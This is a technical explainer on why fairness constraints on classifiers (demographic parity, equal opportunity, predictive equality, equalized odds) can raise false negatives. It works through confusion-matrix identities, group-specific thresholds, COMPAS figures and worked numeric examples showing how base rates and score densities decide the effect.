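# Why fairness constraints on classifiers can raise false negatives, and how label distribution contributes

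## Error rates, base rates and fairness constraints

A classifier is a program that uses patterns in past data to sort cases into two classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will not. Classifiers trained only for accuracy often make mistakes at different rates for different groups of people. A fairness constraint requires some rate, such as the share of applicants accepted or the share of creditworthy applicants rejected, to be equal across groups. Developers can enforce one by changing the training data, the training process or the finished predictions.

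A fairness constraint tends to reduce accuracy because it rules out some classifiers, and the most accurate one may be among them. The added errors can be false negatives, meaning people whose true label is positive but whom the classifier marks negative. This is a common concern, especially where positives are rare. Whether a constraint raises false negatives depends on which rate it equalizes, what the training optimizes for, whether the classifier may use group membership, and how the positives are divided between the groups.

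In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) tested eight methods for reducing bias on each of 32 prediction tasks, for a total of 256 pairings. The classifier caught a significantly smaller share of the positives in the group that had started out ahead in 130 pairings, and a significantly larger share in the other group in 142. Levelling down, where some group loses and none gains, was therefore not the usual pattern. When one group loses and the other gains, total false negatives can rise, fall or stay the same. Some researchers worry about false positives instead. *FairGSE* (2025) presents a fairness method intended to avoid high false positive rates in graph neural networks, which classify linked records such as the users of a social network.

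### The confusion matrix

A confusion matrix compares predictions with true labels. For example, a hospital might screen 1,000 people for a disease, where "positive" means that a person has it.

| | Predicted positive | Predicted negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly positive | 60 (true positives) | 40 (false negatives) | 100 |
| Truly negative | 30 (false positives) | 870 (true negatives) | 900 |
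| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Suppose 100 of 1,000 people have a disease, and a classifier flags 90 people, 60 of them correctly. The base rate is the share of people whose true label is positive, here 10%. The selection rate is the share whom the classifier predicts positive, or 9%. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of truly positive people whom the classifier misses, 40/100 or 40%, and the true positive rate (TPR) is the remaining 60%. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of truly negative people whom it flags, 30/900 or 3.3%. Precision is the share of flagged people who have the disease, 60/90 or 67%. *The Fairness Field Guide* (Carey and Wu, 2022) tabulates eight ratios of this kind, and many fairness criteria amount to equalizing one or two of them across groups.

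The hospital's classifier labels 930 of 1,000 people correctly but misses 40% of those who are sick. This combination of high accuracy and a high false negative rate is typical of class imbalance, where one class is much rarer than the other.

The overall base rate doesn't show how base rates differ between groups. *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance* (Ma, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) expresses it as the average of the groups' base rates, weighted by group size. An overall 10% could therefore mean 10% in every group, or 16% in one half of the population and 4% in the other. "Label distribution" covers both the overall base rate and each group's base rate.

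Most classifiers first compute a score, an estimated probability that the person's label is positive, and then predict positive if the score exceeds a threshold. When the scores are correct and both kinds of error count equally, a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors. *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) starts from this standard result and then covers thresholds that shift under a fairness constraint. Lowering a threshold can only turn negative predictions into positive ones, so it never increases false negatives or reduces false positives.

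### Four constraints

Write Y for the true label, Ŷ for the prediction and A for the group, with two groups a and b.

Demographic parity requires equal selection rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | A = b)

Equal opportunity requires equal true positive rates, and therefore equal false negative rates:

Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A = b)

Predictive equality requires equal false positive rates:

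Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = a) = Pr(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A = b)

Equalized odds requires both equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates (FPR) across groups. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) proposed equalized odds and equal opportunity in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. *Fairness-aware Bayes optimal functional classification* (2025) credits the equal-FPR criterion to Corbett-Davies and colleagues.

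Demographic parity differs from the other three constraints because its definition does not use the true label. Hardt and colleagues object that it can forbid even a perfect classifier. Suppose one group of 500 people contains 250 positives and another group of 500 contains 150. A perfect classifier selects 50% of the first group and 30% of the second, which violates parity. If it must select 200 people from each group, then even with a flawless ranking it misses 50 positives in the first group and wrongly selects 50 negatives in the second. The other three constraints always allow a perfect classifier, although real classifiers make errors.

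Whether to equalize false positive rates or false negative rates across groups depends on which error does more harm. Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017), in *Fairness Beyond Disparate Treatment & Disparate Impact*, suggest equal false positive rates for pretrial detention, where a false positive can jail an innocent person, and equal false negative rates for lending, where a false negative denies a loan to someone who deserved it.

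### Errors and the number selected

Let P be the number of truly positive people and S the number selected. Every truly positive person is either a true positive or a false negative, so P = TP + FN. Every selected person is either a true positive or a false positive, so S = TP + FP. Subtracting one from the other gives

FN − FP = P − S

In the hospital example, the 40 false negatives minus the 30 false positives equal the 100 positives minus the 90 people selected. A classifier that selects fewer people than there are positives must make more false negatives than false positives, however accurate it is. The identity holds for the whole population and within each group.

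Now swap one classifier for another on the same people. P stays fixed. Writing E for total errors, FN + FP, and solving for FN:

change in FN = ½ × (change in E − change in S)

The matching expression for false positives has a plus sign in place of the minus. A fairness constraint raises false negatives exactly when the change in errors exceeds the change in the number selected. If the original classifier was the most accurate one available, E cannot fall. False negatives must then rise if the constraint reduces the number selected, or if it adds errors while leaving that number the same. If the constraint increases the number selected, false negatives can rise, fall or stay the same.

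Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, publish counts on which to try this out. Their data concern COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants in the United States for the risk of reoffending. They compared an accuracy-maximizing model with one that came close to demographic parity, on 1,244 people:

| | Accuracy model | Parity model | Change |
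|---|---|---|---|
| False negatives | 90 | 3 | −87 |
| False positives | 231 | 421 | +190 |
| Total errors | 321 | 424 | +103 |
| People selected | 944 | 1,221 | +277 |

Half of (103 − 277) is −87, as it has to be. The parity model is a rather degenerate solution, since it equalizes selection rates by selecting nearly everyone (1,221 of 1,244 people). But the same pattern appears in a milder case, when Cofone and Khern-am-nuai repeated the exercise with equalized odds. Total errors rose by only 8 and selections by 212, while false negatives fell from 141 to 39. That model met the constraint only loosely, since the two groups' false positive rates still differed by about 21 percentage points. They also report an earlier mortgage study in which a fairness constraint raised approvals from 4,722 to 12,494 for Black applicants and by about 6% for everyone else, and increased the false positive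 rate by 362%.

### The same errors look larger in the rarer class

Ten more missed patients raise the hospital's false negative rate by 10/100, or ten percentage points, while ten more false alarms raise its false positive rate by 10/900, or 1.1 points. The first increase is nine times the second because there are nine negatives per positive. This ratio would be one at a base rate of 50% and 99 at a base rate of 1%.

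Suppose a fairness constraint adds 20 errors to the hospital's classifier and leaves the number flagged at 90. By the formula, false negatives and false positives each rise by ten. The FNR goes from 40% to 50% and the FPR from 3.3% to 4.4%. Anyone comparing only the rates would conclude that the constraint mainly adds missed patients, although the extra errors are split evenly. To keep false negatives at 40, the hospital would have to flag 20 more people, and all 20 extra errors would then be false positives.

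The jump in the FNR still reflects a real change in risk. A sick person's risk of a miss has gone up by ten percentage points, and a healthy person's risk of a false alarm by about one. But whether the constraint has pushed the classifier towards negative predictions, or has only made it less accurate in a population with few positives, can't be determined from the error rates alone. That requires the counts, or at least the selection rate.

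### What "positive" stands for

Hardt and colleagues treat the positive label as the "advantaged" outcome, such as not defaulting on a loan. A false negative is then a creditworthy person who gets no loan. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, uses the label 1 for a defendant who reoffends. Her false negative is a reoffender rated low-risk, and she cites estimates that such an error costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a false positive. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) points out that in cancer screening, a false negative delays treatment, while a false positive may lead only to another round of checks.

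A positive prediction may not benefit the person who receives it, even when the positive label looks like a benefit. In *Not So Fair*, Jorgensen, Richert and colleagues (2023) warn that fairness constraints sometimes rely on the assumption that it does. For example, a borrower whom the model wrongly expects to repay gets the loan, defaults, and may end up worse off than if the lender had refused.

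Swapping which outcome is coded as positive turns every false negative into a false positive. It also turns equal opportunity into predictive equality, but leaves demographic parity and equalized odds unchanged. The two codings are easy to confuse. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai define "positive" as high risk in one part of their article, but their conclusion describes false negatives as low-risk people whom the model rates high risk. Their counts fit the second definition, with 58% of Black defendants and 71% of other defendants positive. Under the first definition, those figures would mean that Black defendants were less often high risk, whereas Chouldechova, using COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, reports a higher reoffending rate for Black defendants (51%) than for white defendants (39%).

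A claim that a fairness constraint raised or lowered false negatives is meaningful only if we know which class is positive. If "positive" means low risk, the parity model cuts the false negative rate from 11% to 0.4%. If "positive" means high risk, the same predictions raise the rate from 52% to 95%.

### Unequal base rates

Groups with different base rates create a further difficulty, and it arises before anyone chooses an algorithm. Chouldechova derives it from the confusion matrix. Let p be the base rate and PPV the precision (positive predictive value). Among the people selected, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive. The true positives make up a share p(1 − FNR) of the population, and dividing by the share of people who are truly negative, 1 − p, gives

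FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The hospital's figures satisfy it: 1/9 × 1/2 × 0.6 = 0.033.

If two groups have equal precision and equal false negative rates but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. With Chouldechova's base rates of 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have to be about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. All three measures can be equal only if the base rates match or in degenerate cases, such as a classifier that makes no false positives.

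In the public dispute over COMPAS, the news organization ProPublica and the tool's developer, Northpointe, both made accurate claims, but about different measures. ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had labelled 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants low risk (figures as given by Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026, in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*). Northpointe replied that high-risk labels were about equally precise for both groups.

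The impossibility applies to exact equality, and approximate equality is sometimes achievable. The method in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* (2025) satisfies equal precision, equal opportunity and equal false omission rates (the share of positives among people predicted negative) at once, within a tolerance of 0.10. At a tolerance of 0.05, often no classifier met the full set of constraints under study.

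Darapaneni and colleagues also simulate the conflict, with 20,000 people in two equal groups whose base rates are 50% and 30%. At a common threshold of 0.5, the groups have fairly close precision (73.1% and 68.5%), but the FNR is 28.2% in the first group and 52.6% in the second, and the FPR is 26.7% and 9.3%. Lowering the second group's threshold to 0.3 brings both of its error rates to about 27%, close to the first group's, but reduces its precision to 53.9% and overall accuracy from 75.1% to 72.9%. The lower threshold selects about 2,000 more people and adds about 450 errors in total, while false negatives fall by about 780 and the overall FNR drops from 37% to 28%.

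Raising the first group's threshold could instead bring its error rates to the second group's level, because the simulation gives both groups an equally informative signal. This would add about 350 errors, slightly fewer than the previous adjustment, and remove about 2,100 selections. False negatives would rise by about 1,200, and the overall FNR from 37% to 53%.

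## Separate thresholds for each group: which way the errors move

In Darapaneni and colleagues' simulation, a developer could equalize the groups' error rates by lowering one group's threshold, which cut false negatives, or by raising the other's, which added them. The constraint also allows many combinations of the two. A developer who also wants as few errors as possible has far fewer options. Whether false negatives rise or fall then depends mostly on how many people in each group have scores close to the threshold.

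The results below apply to group-aware classifiers, which may use group membership to classify people. The results also assume that the scores are correct, so 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 are truly positive.

### The most accurate rule under demographic parity

Zeng, Cheng and Dobriban (2024), in *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing*, derived the classifier that makes the fewest errors while keeping the gap in selection rates within a chosen tolerance. It uses one threshold per group. Call the advantaged group a (the one with the higher selection rate before the constraint) and the disadvantaged group b, and let p be each group's share of the population. The thresholds are

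advantaged group: 1/2 + t/(2pₐ)

disadvantaged group: 1/2 − t/(2p_b)

The number t is the same in both lines. It is zero if the unconstrained classifier already satisfies the constraint, and otherwise just large enough to bring the gap within the tolerance. (One corollary in the 2024 paper prints the parity shift as t/p. The paper's general theorem gives t/(2p), as does an earlier version of the work, Zeng, Dobriban and Cheng (2022), in *Bayes-Optimal Classifiers under Group Fairness*.)

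The formula comes from comparing the errors added by two ways of closing the gap in selection rates. Suppose the advantaged group's threshold is c and the classifier rejects one more person, whose score is just above c. With probability c that person is truly positive, and the rejection creates a false negative. With probability 1 − c the person is truly negative, and the rejection removes a false positive. Expected errors therefore rise by c − (1 − c), or 2c − 1. Lowering the group's selection rate by one percentage point means rejecting another 1% of the group, so each unit of gap closed this way adds pₐ(2c − 1) errors, measured as a share of the whole population. Accepting more people from the disadvantaged group at a threshold c′ adds p_b(1 − 2c′) per unit.

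If one threshold adjustment adds fewer errors per unit than the other, the developer can reduce total errors by relying more on that adjustment and less on the other. At the optimum, both add errors at the same rate. Setting both rates to t and solving for the thresholds gives the formula.

So t is the rate at which accuracy falls as the gap narrows. It starts at zero, because a person with a score of exactly 1/2 is equally likely to be in either class, and changing the prediction doesn't affect accuracy on average. It grows as the thresholds move apart. Zeng and colleagues prove a general version of this, in which each further cut in the gap reduces accuracy by at least as much as the one before.

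How far each threshold moves also depends on the group's share of the population. If one group makes up 18% and the other 82%, the smaller group's threshold moves about 4.6 times as far, because it takes fewer changed decisions to shift a small group's selection rate by one percentage point.

Group-specific thresholds predate 2024. In *The cost of fairness in classification*, Menon and Williamson (2017) showed that the best classifier applies a different constant threshold to each group when group membership is an input, but they left the size of the correction as a tuning parameter. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) rewrites this rule in log-odds and lets developers adjust t after training.

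A developer can end up with separate thresholds without setting any by hand. Zeng and colleagues show that resampling the training data, or weighting errors differently by group, can lead to the same classifier. For a group whose threshold should be 0.618, the resampling multiplies the number of negatives by 0.618 and the number of positives by 0.382, apart from a common scaling factor. An ordinary classifier trained on the altered data would then be stricter with that group, as if its threshold were 0.618.

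### What each group gains or loses

Yang, Chang and Chen (2026) prove in *Fairness May Backfire* how such a rule affects each group under demographic parity, equal opportunity or predictive equality, at any tolerance. When the most accurate group-aware classifier that meets the constraint replaces the unconstrained one, the constrained rate falls or stays the same in the advantaged group, and rises or stays the same in the disadvantaged group. The theorem holds for score distributions of any shape, provided scores don't pile up on single values.

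The fairness constraint raises the advantaged group's threshold, which can only remove people from the selected set, and lowers the disadvantaged group's threshold, which can only add them. Within each group, selection rate, true positive rate and false positive rate therefore all move in the same direction, whichever of them is constrained. The advantaged group's false negative rate can't fall, and the disadvantaged group's can't rise. A tighter tolerance moves both groups' rates further in the same directions. Yang and colleagues also show that these results don't extend to classifiers that aren't allowed to use group membership, where both groups can end up worse off.

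Precision moves the opposite way. In the advantaged group, the classifier drops its least promising selections, so precision rises or stays the same. In the disadvantaged group, it adds people who are less promising than those it had already selected, so precision falls or stays the same.

That loss of precision can hurt the group that the constraint favours. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) models a bank that lends by credit score, using 301,536 scores from 2003 and treating Black borrowers as 18% of the population. It assumes that a repaid loan raises the borrower's score by 75 points and a default lowers it by 150, so a loan raises scores on average only if the chance of repayment exceeds two thirds. When a default costs the bank four times what a repaid loan earns, demographic parity leads it to lend so freely to Black borrowers that their average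 score falls, while equal opportunity does not. When a default costs ten times what a repaid loan earns, the bank lends strictly enough that their average score does not fall under demographic parity either.

"Advantaged" refers to the rate that the constraint equalizes, so the same group can be advantaged under one constraint and disadvantaged under another. Suppose a lender accepts 10% of one group, including 67% of its creditworthy applicants, and 25% of another group, including 50% of its creditworthy applicants. The first group is disadvantaged under demographic parity but advantaged under equal opportunity, so equal opportunity would raise its threshold. Liu and colleagues prove that equal opportunity can reduce the number of people selected from the group with the lower selection rate, whereas demographic parity never does.

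### The net effect on false negatives

One group has more false negatives and the other has fewer. Zeng and colleagues have no theorem on whether the total rises, but this can be derived from their formula.

Let gₐ be the density of the advantaged group's scores at 1/2, and g_b the same for the disadvantaged group. A density of 1 means that a narrow band of scores, say 0.50 to 0.51, holds about 1% of the group. Raising the advantaged group's threshold by t/(2pₐ) removes a share of about gₐ × t/(2pₐ) of that group. Multiplying by the group's size, pₐ, turns this into a share of the whole population, and pₐ cancels, leaving gₐ × t/2. The same steps show that the disadvantaged group gains g_b × t/2. For a small t, then,

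change in overall selection rate ≈ (t/2) × (g_b − gₐ)

Group size has dropped out. A smaller group's threshold moves further, but over fewer people, and the two effects cancel exactly.

A change in false negatives equals half the change in total errors minus half the change in the number selected. Near a threshold of 1/2, total errors hardly change at first, because the affected people are near coin tosses. This leaves

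change in false negatives ≈ (t/4) × (gₐ − g_b)

as a share of the population. False negatives rise when the advantaged group has more of its members near the threshold, in proportion to its size, than the disadvantaged group has.

This is common when positives are rare. Most scores in both groups are then well below 1/2, and only the upper tail reaches the threshold. The group with the higher base rate usually has the thicker tail, so it has more members both above 1/2 and close to it. Raising its threshold therefore rejects more people than lowering the other group's threshold by a similar amount accepts. When positives are common, most scores are above 1/2, and the disadvantaged group has more members near the threshold because its scores are lower.

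For more than two groups under exact parity, Zeng and colleagues give each group its own constant tₐ, positive for some groups and negative for others, with the constants summing to zero. The overall selection rate changes by about minus one half of the sum of tₐ × gₐ. The rate falls if, on balance, the groups with higher thresholds have more people near 1/2. When people belong to several protected categories, such as race and sex, *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Multiple Sensitive Features* (2025) shows that the optimal threshold is still a corrected version of the original one.

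### A worked example

This example has 12,000 people, split equally between groups A and B. Scores s run from 0 to 1, with density 2(1 − s) in group A and 4(1 − s)³ in group B, so most members of both groups have low scores. The base rate is 1/3 in group A (2,000 positives) and 1/5 in group B (1,200 positives).

The share of group A with a score above s is (1 − s)², and the share of group B is (1 − s)⁴. At a common threshold of 1/2, the classifier selects 25% of group A and 6.25% of group B, so group A is advantaged. The density at 1/2 is 1 for group A and 0.5 for group B, so the approximation predicts more false negatives.

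With equal groups, the thresholds under parity are 1/2 + t and 1/2 − t. Exact parity requires (1/2 − t)² = (1/2 + t)⁴, which gives t = 0.118 and thresholds of 0.618 and 0.382.

| | Common threshold | Parity thresholds |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, group A | 0.500 | 0.618 |
| Threshold, group B | 0.500 | 0.382 |
| Selected, group A | 1,500 (25.0%) | 875 (14.6%) |
| Selected, group B | 375 (6.3%) | 875 (14.6%) |
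| Selected, total | 1,875 (15.6%) | 1,751 (14.6%) |
| False negatives, group A | 1,000 (50.0%) | 1,348 (67.4%) |
| False negatives, group B | 975 (81.3%) | 757 (63.1%) |
| False negatives, total | 1,975 (61.7%) | 2,105 (65.8%) |
| False positives, total | 650 (7.39%) | 656 (7.45%) |

(Percentages for false negatives and false positives are the FNR and FPR. Rounding explains why the two groups' selections add up to one less than the total.)

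The constraint adds 136 errors, and 130 of them are false negatives. The classifier drops 625 people from group A, of whom 348 are truly positive, and adds 500 people from group B, of whom 218 are truly positive. False negatives rise because the classifier adds fewer people than it drops, and those it adds are less likely to be positive (44% against 56%).

The overall FPR stays steady because a fall in group A, from 12.5% to 5.6%, offsets a rise in group B, from 3.1% to 9.0%. As Yang and colleagues' theorem requires, precision rises from 67% to 75% in group A and falls from 60% to 51% in group B.

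A looser constraint raises the FNR less, though not in proportion. Thresholds of 0.55 and 0.45 narrow the gap in selection rates from 19 points to 11 and bring the overall FNR to 63.8%, half of the way to its value under exact parity. They also reduce the number of selections by 111, compared with 124 under exact parity.

The FNR of 65.8% results from maximizing accuracy under parity, not from parity alone. Parity would also be satisfied by selecting 25% of each group, which gives an FNR of 48%, or 6.25% of each group, which gives 83%. But these options make 2,897 and 2,875 errors respectively, compared with 2,761 for the optimal thresholds under parity and 2,625 with no constraint.

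### The mirror image

If we swap the labels, so that "positive" means what "negative" meant before, each score s becomes 1 − s and the base rates become 2/3 and 4/5. Group B becomes the advantaged group, with 94% of its members selected, compared with 75% of group A's. The optimal classifier still sorts people the same way, with thresholds on the new scores of 0.618 for group B and 0.382 for group A.

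This time the overall FPR rises from 61.7% to 65.8%, while the FNR stays near 7.4%. The overall selection rate rises from 84.4% to 85.4%, so demographic parity does not inherently favour negative predictions. In both versions the extra errors fall mainly on the rarer class, because the advantaged group has more people near the threshold when positives are rare and fewer when they are common.

Weighting the two kinds of error unequally can reverse the direction, even with the same population. Zeng and colleagues extend their result to a developer who weights false positives by c and false negatives by 1 − c. The unconstrained threshold is then c instead of 1/2, and the constraint moves one group's threshold above c and the other's below it. If a false negative counts four times as much as a false positive, c is 0.2. With the original labels, the densities at 0.2 are 1.6 for group A and 2.05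 for group B, so the disadvantaged group now has more people near the threshold. The parity thresholds are 0.26 for group A and 0.14 for group B. The overall FNR falls slightly, from 16.4% to 16.0%, and the FPR rises from 41% to 44%.

### Where the density condition fails

The approximation uses the density at 1/2, but the thresholds in the example moved by 0.118, which isn't small. It predicts that the selection rate falls by 3.0 percentage points, whereas the true fall is 1.0. Density decreases as group A's threshold rises, and it increases as group B's threshold falls. An exact version replaces each density at 1/2 with the average density over the range the group's threshold crosses. Those averages are 0.88 for group A and 0.71 for group B, and they give the true fall of 1.0 point.

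When the two densities at 1/2 are close, this correction can determine the sign. Suppose group A's scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and group B has the density 2(1 − s). Both densities at 1/2 are then 1, so the approximation predicts no change. But at the parity thresholds, which are again 0.618 and 0.382, the overall selection rate rises from 37.5% to 38.2%. The FNR also rises, from 35.0% to 36.0%, because the people the classifier adds are less likely to be positive than those it drops.

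A theorem from Liu and colleagues gives another way to determine whether parity raises or lowers the number of people selected. It characterizes the selection rate that a profit-maximizing institution chooses under parity. Applied to accuracy, where selecting a person with score s is worth 2s − 1, it gives an exact test. The test is based on the cutoff in each group that would select a share of its members equal to the old overall selection rate. If the average of these cutoffs, weighted by group size, is below 1/2, parity reduces the number selected. If the average is above 1/2, parity increases it. In the worked example, the cutoffs that select 15.6% of each group are 0.605 and 0.371. They average 0.488, so selections fall.

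When scores are well separated, rare positives no longer lead to extra false negatives. Suppose the features predict the label very well in group A, so that 30% of its members have scores between 0.8 and 1 and the other 70% have scores between 0 and 0.2. Group B keeps its density of 4(1 − s)³. The overall base rate is 27%, almost the same as before. Group A's threshold rises from 0.5 to 0.74, but everyone in the group who was selected before is still selected. Group B's threshold has to fall to 0.26 to bring its selection rate up to 30%. The overall FNR drops from 43% to 27%, and the FPR rises from 3.8% to 14.2%.

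If the clear scores belong to the disadvantaged group, the result is far worse for people who are truly positive. Suppose group A has its original density of 2(1 − s), while 5% of group B score between 0.8 and 1 and the rest score below 0.1. Lowering group B's threshold from 0.5 to 0.22 adds nobody, so the whole adjustment must come from group A, whose selection rate drops from 25% to 5%. Group A's FNR rises from 50% to 87%, and the overall FNR rises from 50% to 79%.

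That second case is levelling down, since group A loses and group B gains nothing. It doesn't contradict Yang and colleagues, whose theorem allows the disadvantaged group's rate to stay the same. But their statement that group-aware constraints improve outcomes for the disadvantaged group holds only in a weak sense, because the improvement can be zero. A developer can check for the problem beforehand by counting how many people in the disadvantaged group have scores below the threshold but within reach of it.

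### Equal opportunity and predictive equality

Under equal opportunity the rate to equalize is the true positive rate, and the price of closing the gap changes accordingly. A person with score s counts towards the true positive rate only with probability s. Let qₐ and q_b be the shares of the whole population who belong to each group and are truly positive. Zeng and colleagues' thresholds are

advantaged group: qₐ/(2qₐ − t)

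disadvantaged group: q_b/(2q_b + t)

Menon and Williamson show that demographic parity adds a constant to a group's threshold or subtracts one from it, while equal opportunity in effect multiplies each group's scores by a constant before comparing them with 1/2. In the worked example, the multipliers are about 0.83 for group A and 1.28 for group B.

Predictive equality, which equalizes false positive rates, follows the same pattern with negatives in place of positives. Here are the results for the 12,000 people of the worked example:

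| | No constraint | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Predictive equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds, A and B | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.62, 0.38 | 0.60, 0.39 | 0.58, 0.41 |
| Selected | 1,875 | 1,751 | 1,784 | 1,807 |
| FNR, group A | 50.0% | 67.4% | 64.8% | 61.9% |
| FNR, group B | 81.3% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 67.3% |
| FNR, overall | 61.7% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 63.9% |
| FPR, overall | 7.39% | 7.45% | 7.47% | 7.41% |

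All three constraints raise the overall FNR by two to four points and leave the FPR almost unchanged. Equal opportunity is meant to treat truly positive people equally, but it does so by giving each group an FNR of 64.8%, which is higher than the overall FNR before the constraint.

For equal opportunity, repeating the derivation with the new thresholds shows that selections fall, for a small t, when the advantaged group has the larger ratio of score density at 1/2 to base rate. In the example, the ratios are 3 for group A and 2.5 for group B. These are proportionally closer than the densities compared under parity, which were 1 and 0.5, because a group with few positives needs few extra selections to raise its true positive rate.

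The formula also gives the most accurate thresholds under equal opportunity in Darapaneni and colleagues' simulation, which are 0.60 and 0.39. If the signal follows a normal distribution, the overall FNR is about 40%, slightly higher than the 37% at the common threshold used without a constraint. It falls between the 28% and 53% produced by the two one-sided adjustments.

These thresholds also equalize the false positive rates here because the signal is equally informative in both groups. Usually, equalized odds requires more than moving each group's threshold, and the group whose labels are harder to predict then limits how low the other group's error rates can be.

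### Thresholds fitted to real data

The theorems apply to whole populations with correct scores. A developer estimates the scores and then chooses thresholds on a limited sample, and the outcome can differ from the theory, even in direction. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) reports on demographic parity constraints applied to trained models in eight domains. On law school data, the constraint cut the gap in selection rates by more than 90% for both models. On COMPAS, a criminal risk dataset, it widened the gap for two of the three models.

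Small groups explain part of this. In the COMPAS test data, groups of fewer than 30 people determined the measured gap, so a few decisions could change it substantially. The healthcare data had a different problem. The constraint reduced the gap by more than 80% for two models but nearly tripled it, from 0.089 to 0.253, for a third, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees). The study traces this increase to the data used to fit the thresholds.

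Such results limit what a developer can infer from the theorem, but they don't refute Yang and colleagues, who set out to separate the effect of the constraint from sampling noise. If the scores are correct and the thresholds are optimal, a constraint on a group-aware system can't raise false negatives in the disadvantaged group. If they rise anyway, the cause must be the scores, the fitted thresholds or the sample used to measure the errors.

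## Equalized odds: the harder-to-predict group sets the limit

Equalized odds requires both the true positive rate and the false positive rate to be equal across groups. Thresholds that equalize one rate usually leave the other unequal. To equalize both, a developer generally has to make predictions for the easier-to-predict group less accurate than they could be. Whether this adds false negatives or false positives depends mainly on how well the scores work in the harder-to-predict group and on the overall base rate.

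### ROC curves and the points each group can reach

A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots a classifier's true positive rate (vertical axis) against its false positive rate (horizontal axis) at different thresholds. A threshold above every score rejects everyone, giving the point (0, 0). Lowering the threshold produces more true positives and more false positives, which moves the point up and to the right until the classifier accepts everyone at (1, 1). A perfect classifier would be at (0, 1), and random guessing gives the diagonal from (0, 0) to (1, 1).

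Each group has its own curve. In the earlier example of 12,000 people, a false positive rate of 5% allows a true positive rate of 30.7% in group A but only 25.5% in group B. Group A's curve is higher at every false positive rate between 0 and 1, so group B is harder to predict.

Hardt and colleagues use these curves to find the best classifier under equalized odds. The constraint requires both groups to be at the same point on the graph. A group can reach any point on its own curve, and any point between the curve and the diagonal if the classifier makes some decisions at random. It can't get above its curve without better scores, so the shared point must lie on or below both curves, and the best options are on whichever curve is lower. If the curves cross, each group sets the limit over part of the range.

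### How the base rate determines the best point

Let b be the overall base rate. Once both groups have the same TPR and FPR, the share of people whom the classifier gets wrong is

error = b × (1 − TPR) + (1 − b) × FPR

This is a special case of a formula in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics* that sums each group's errors, weighted by the group's size and base rate. When the groups have equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates, the sum depends only on the overall base rate.

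Suppose the classifier accepts slightly more people, which raises the FPR by a small amount d. This adds (1 − b) × d false positives, as a share of the population. It also removes b × d × slope false negatives, where the slope is the steepness of the common curve at that point. Accepting more people therefore reduces total errors only while

slope > (1 − b)/b

The best common curve gets flatter towards the right, so the developer should keep lowering the threshold until the slope falls to the required value. At a base rate of 10%, that value is 9, so the TPR must rise by at least nine points for each point the FPR rises. If a group is hard to predict, its curve may never be that steep.

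The rule also works when the two kinds of error have different costs. Provost and Fawcett's *Robust Classification for Imprecise Environments* multiplies the ratio of negatives to positives by the cost of a false positive divided by the cost of a false negative. With five negatives for every positive, the required slope is 5 if both errors cost the same, but 1/5 if a false negative costs 25 times as much as a false positive.

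### When the best common classifier rejects everyone

In a simple example, two groups have equal size and the same base rate. The classifier can reach an FPR of 0.05 and a TPR of 0.8 in the easy group, and an FPR of 0.1 and a TPR of 0.6 in the hard group. It can also reach any point on the straight lines from each group's point to (0, 0) and (1, 1) by randomly mixing its usual rule with rejecting or accepting everyone.

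The hard group's curve is the lower one throughout, so it limits both groups. Its slope is 6 up to the point (0.1, 0.6) and 0.44 after it. The easy group's slopes are 16 and 0.21. Comparing them with the required slope gives the most accurate classifier at each base rate:

| Base rate | Required slope | Easy group, no constraint | Hard group, no constraint | Both groups, equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
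| 10% | 9 | FNR 20%, FPR 5% | FNR 100%, FPR 0% | FNR 100%, FPR 0% |
| 50% | 1 | FNR 20%, FPR 5% | FNR 40%, FPR 10% | FNR 40%, FPR 10% |
| 80% | 0.25 | FNR 20%, FPR 5% | FNR 0%, FPR 100% | FNR 0%, FPR 100% |

At a base rate of 10%, the most accurate classifier rejects everyone in the hard group even without a fairness constraint. Under equalized odds, it rejects everyone in the easy group too, which raises that group's FNR from 20% to 100%. With 1,000 people in each group, total false negatives rise from 120 to 200 and total false positives fall from 45 to zero. The hard group gains nothing from the change, which makes it a case of levelling down.

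At a base rate of 80%, the classifier accepts everyone instead. The easy group's FPR goes from 5% to 100%, and total false negatives fall from 160 to zero. The classifier rejects everyone at base rates below 1/7 (about 14%) and accepts everyone at base rates above 9/13 (about 69%). Between those values, the constraint doubles both of the easy group's error rates.

The first result comes as much from minimizing total errors as from equalized odds. At a base rate of 10%, the developer could also satisfy the constraint by putting both groups at (0.1, 0.6). The overall FNR would be 40%, lower than the 60% without any constraint. But this classifier makes 260 errors, while the one that rejects everyone makes 200. The classifier at (0.1, 0.6) is the better choice if a false negative counts more than 1.5 times as much as a false positive.

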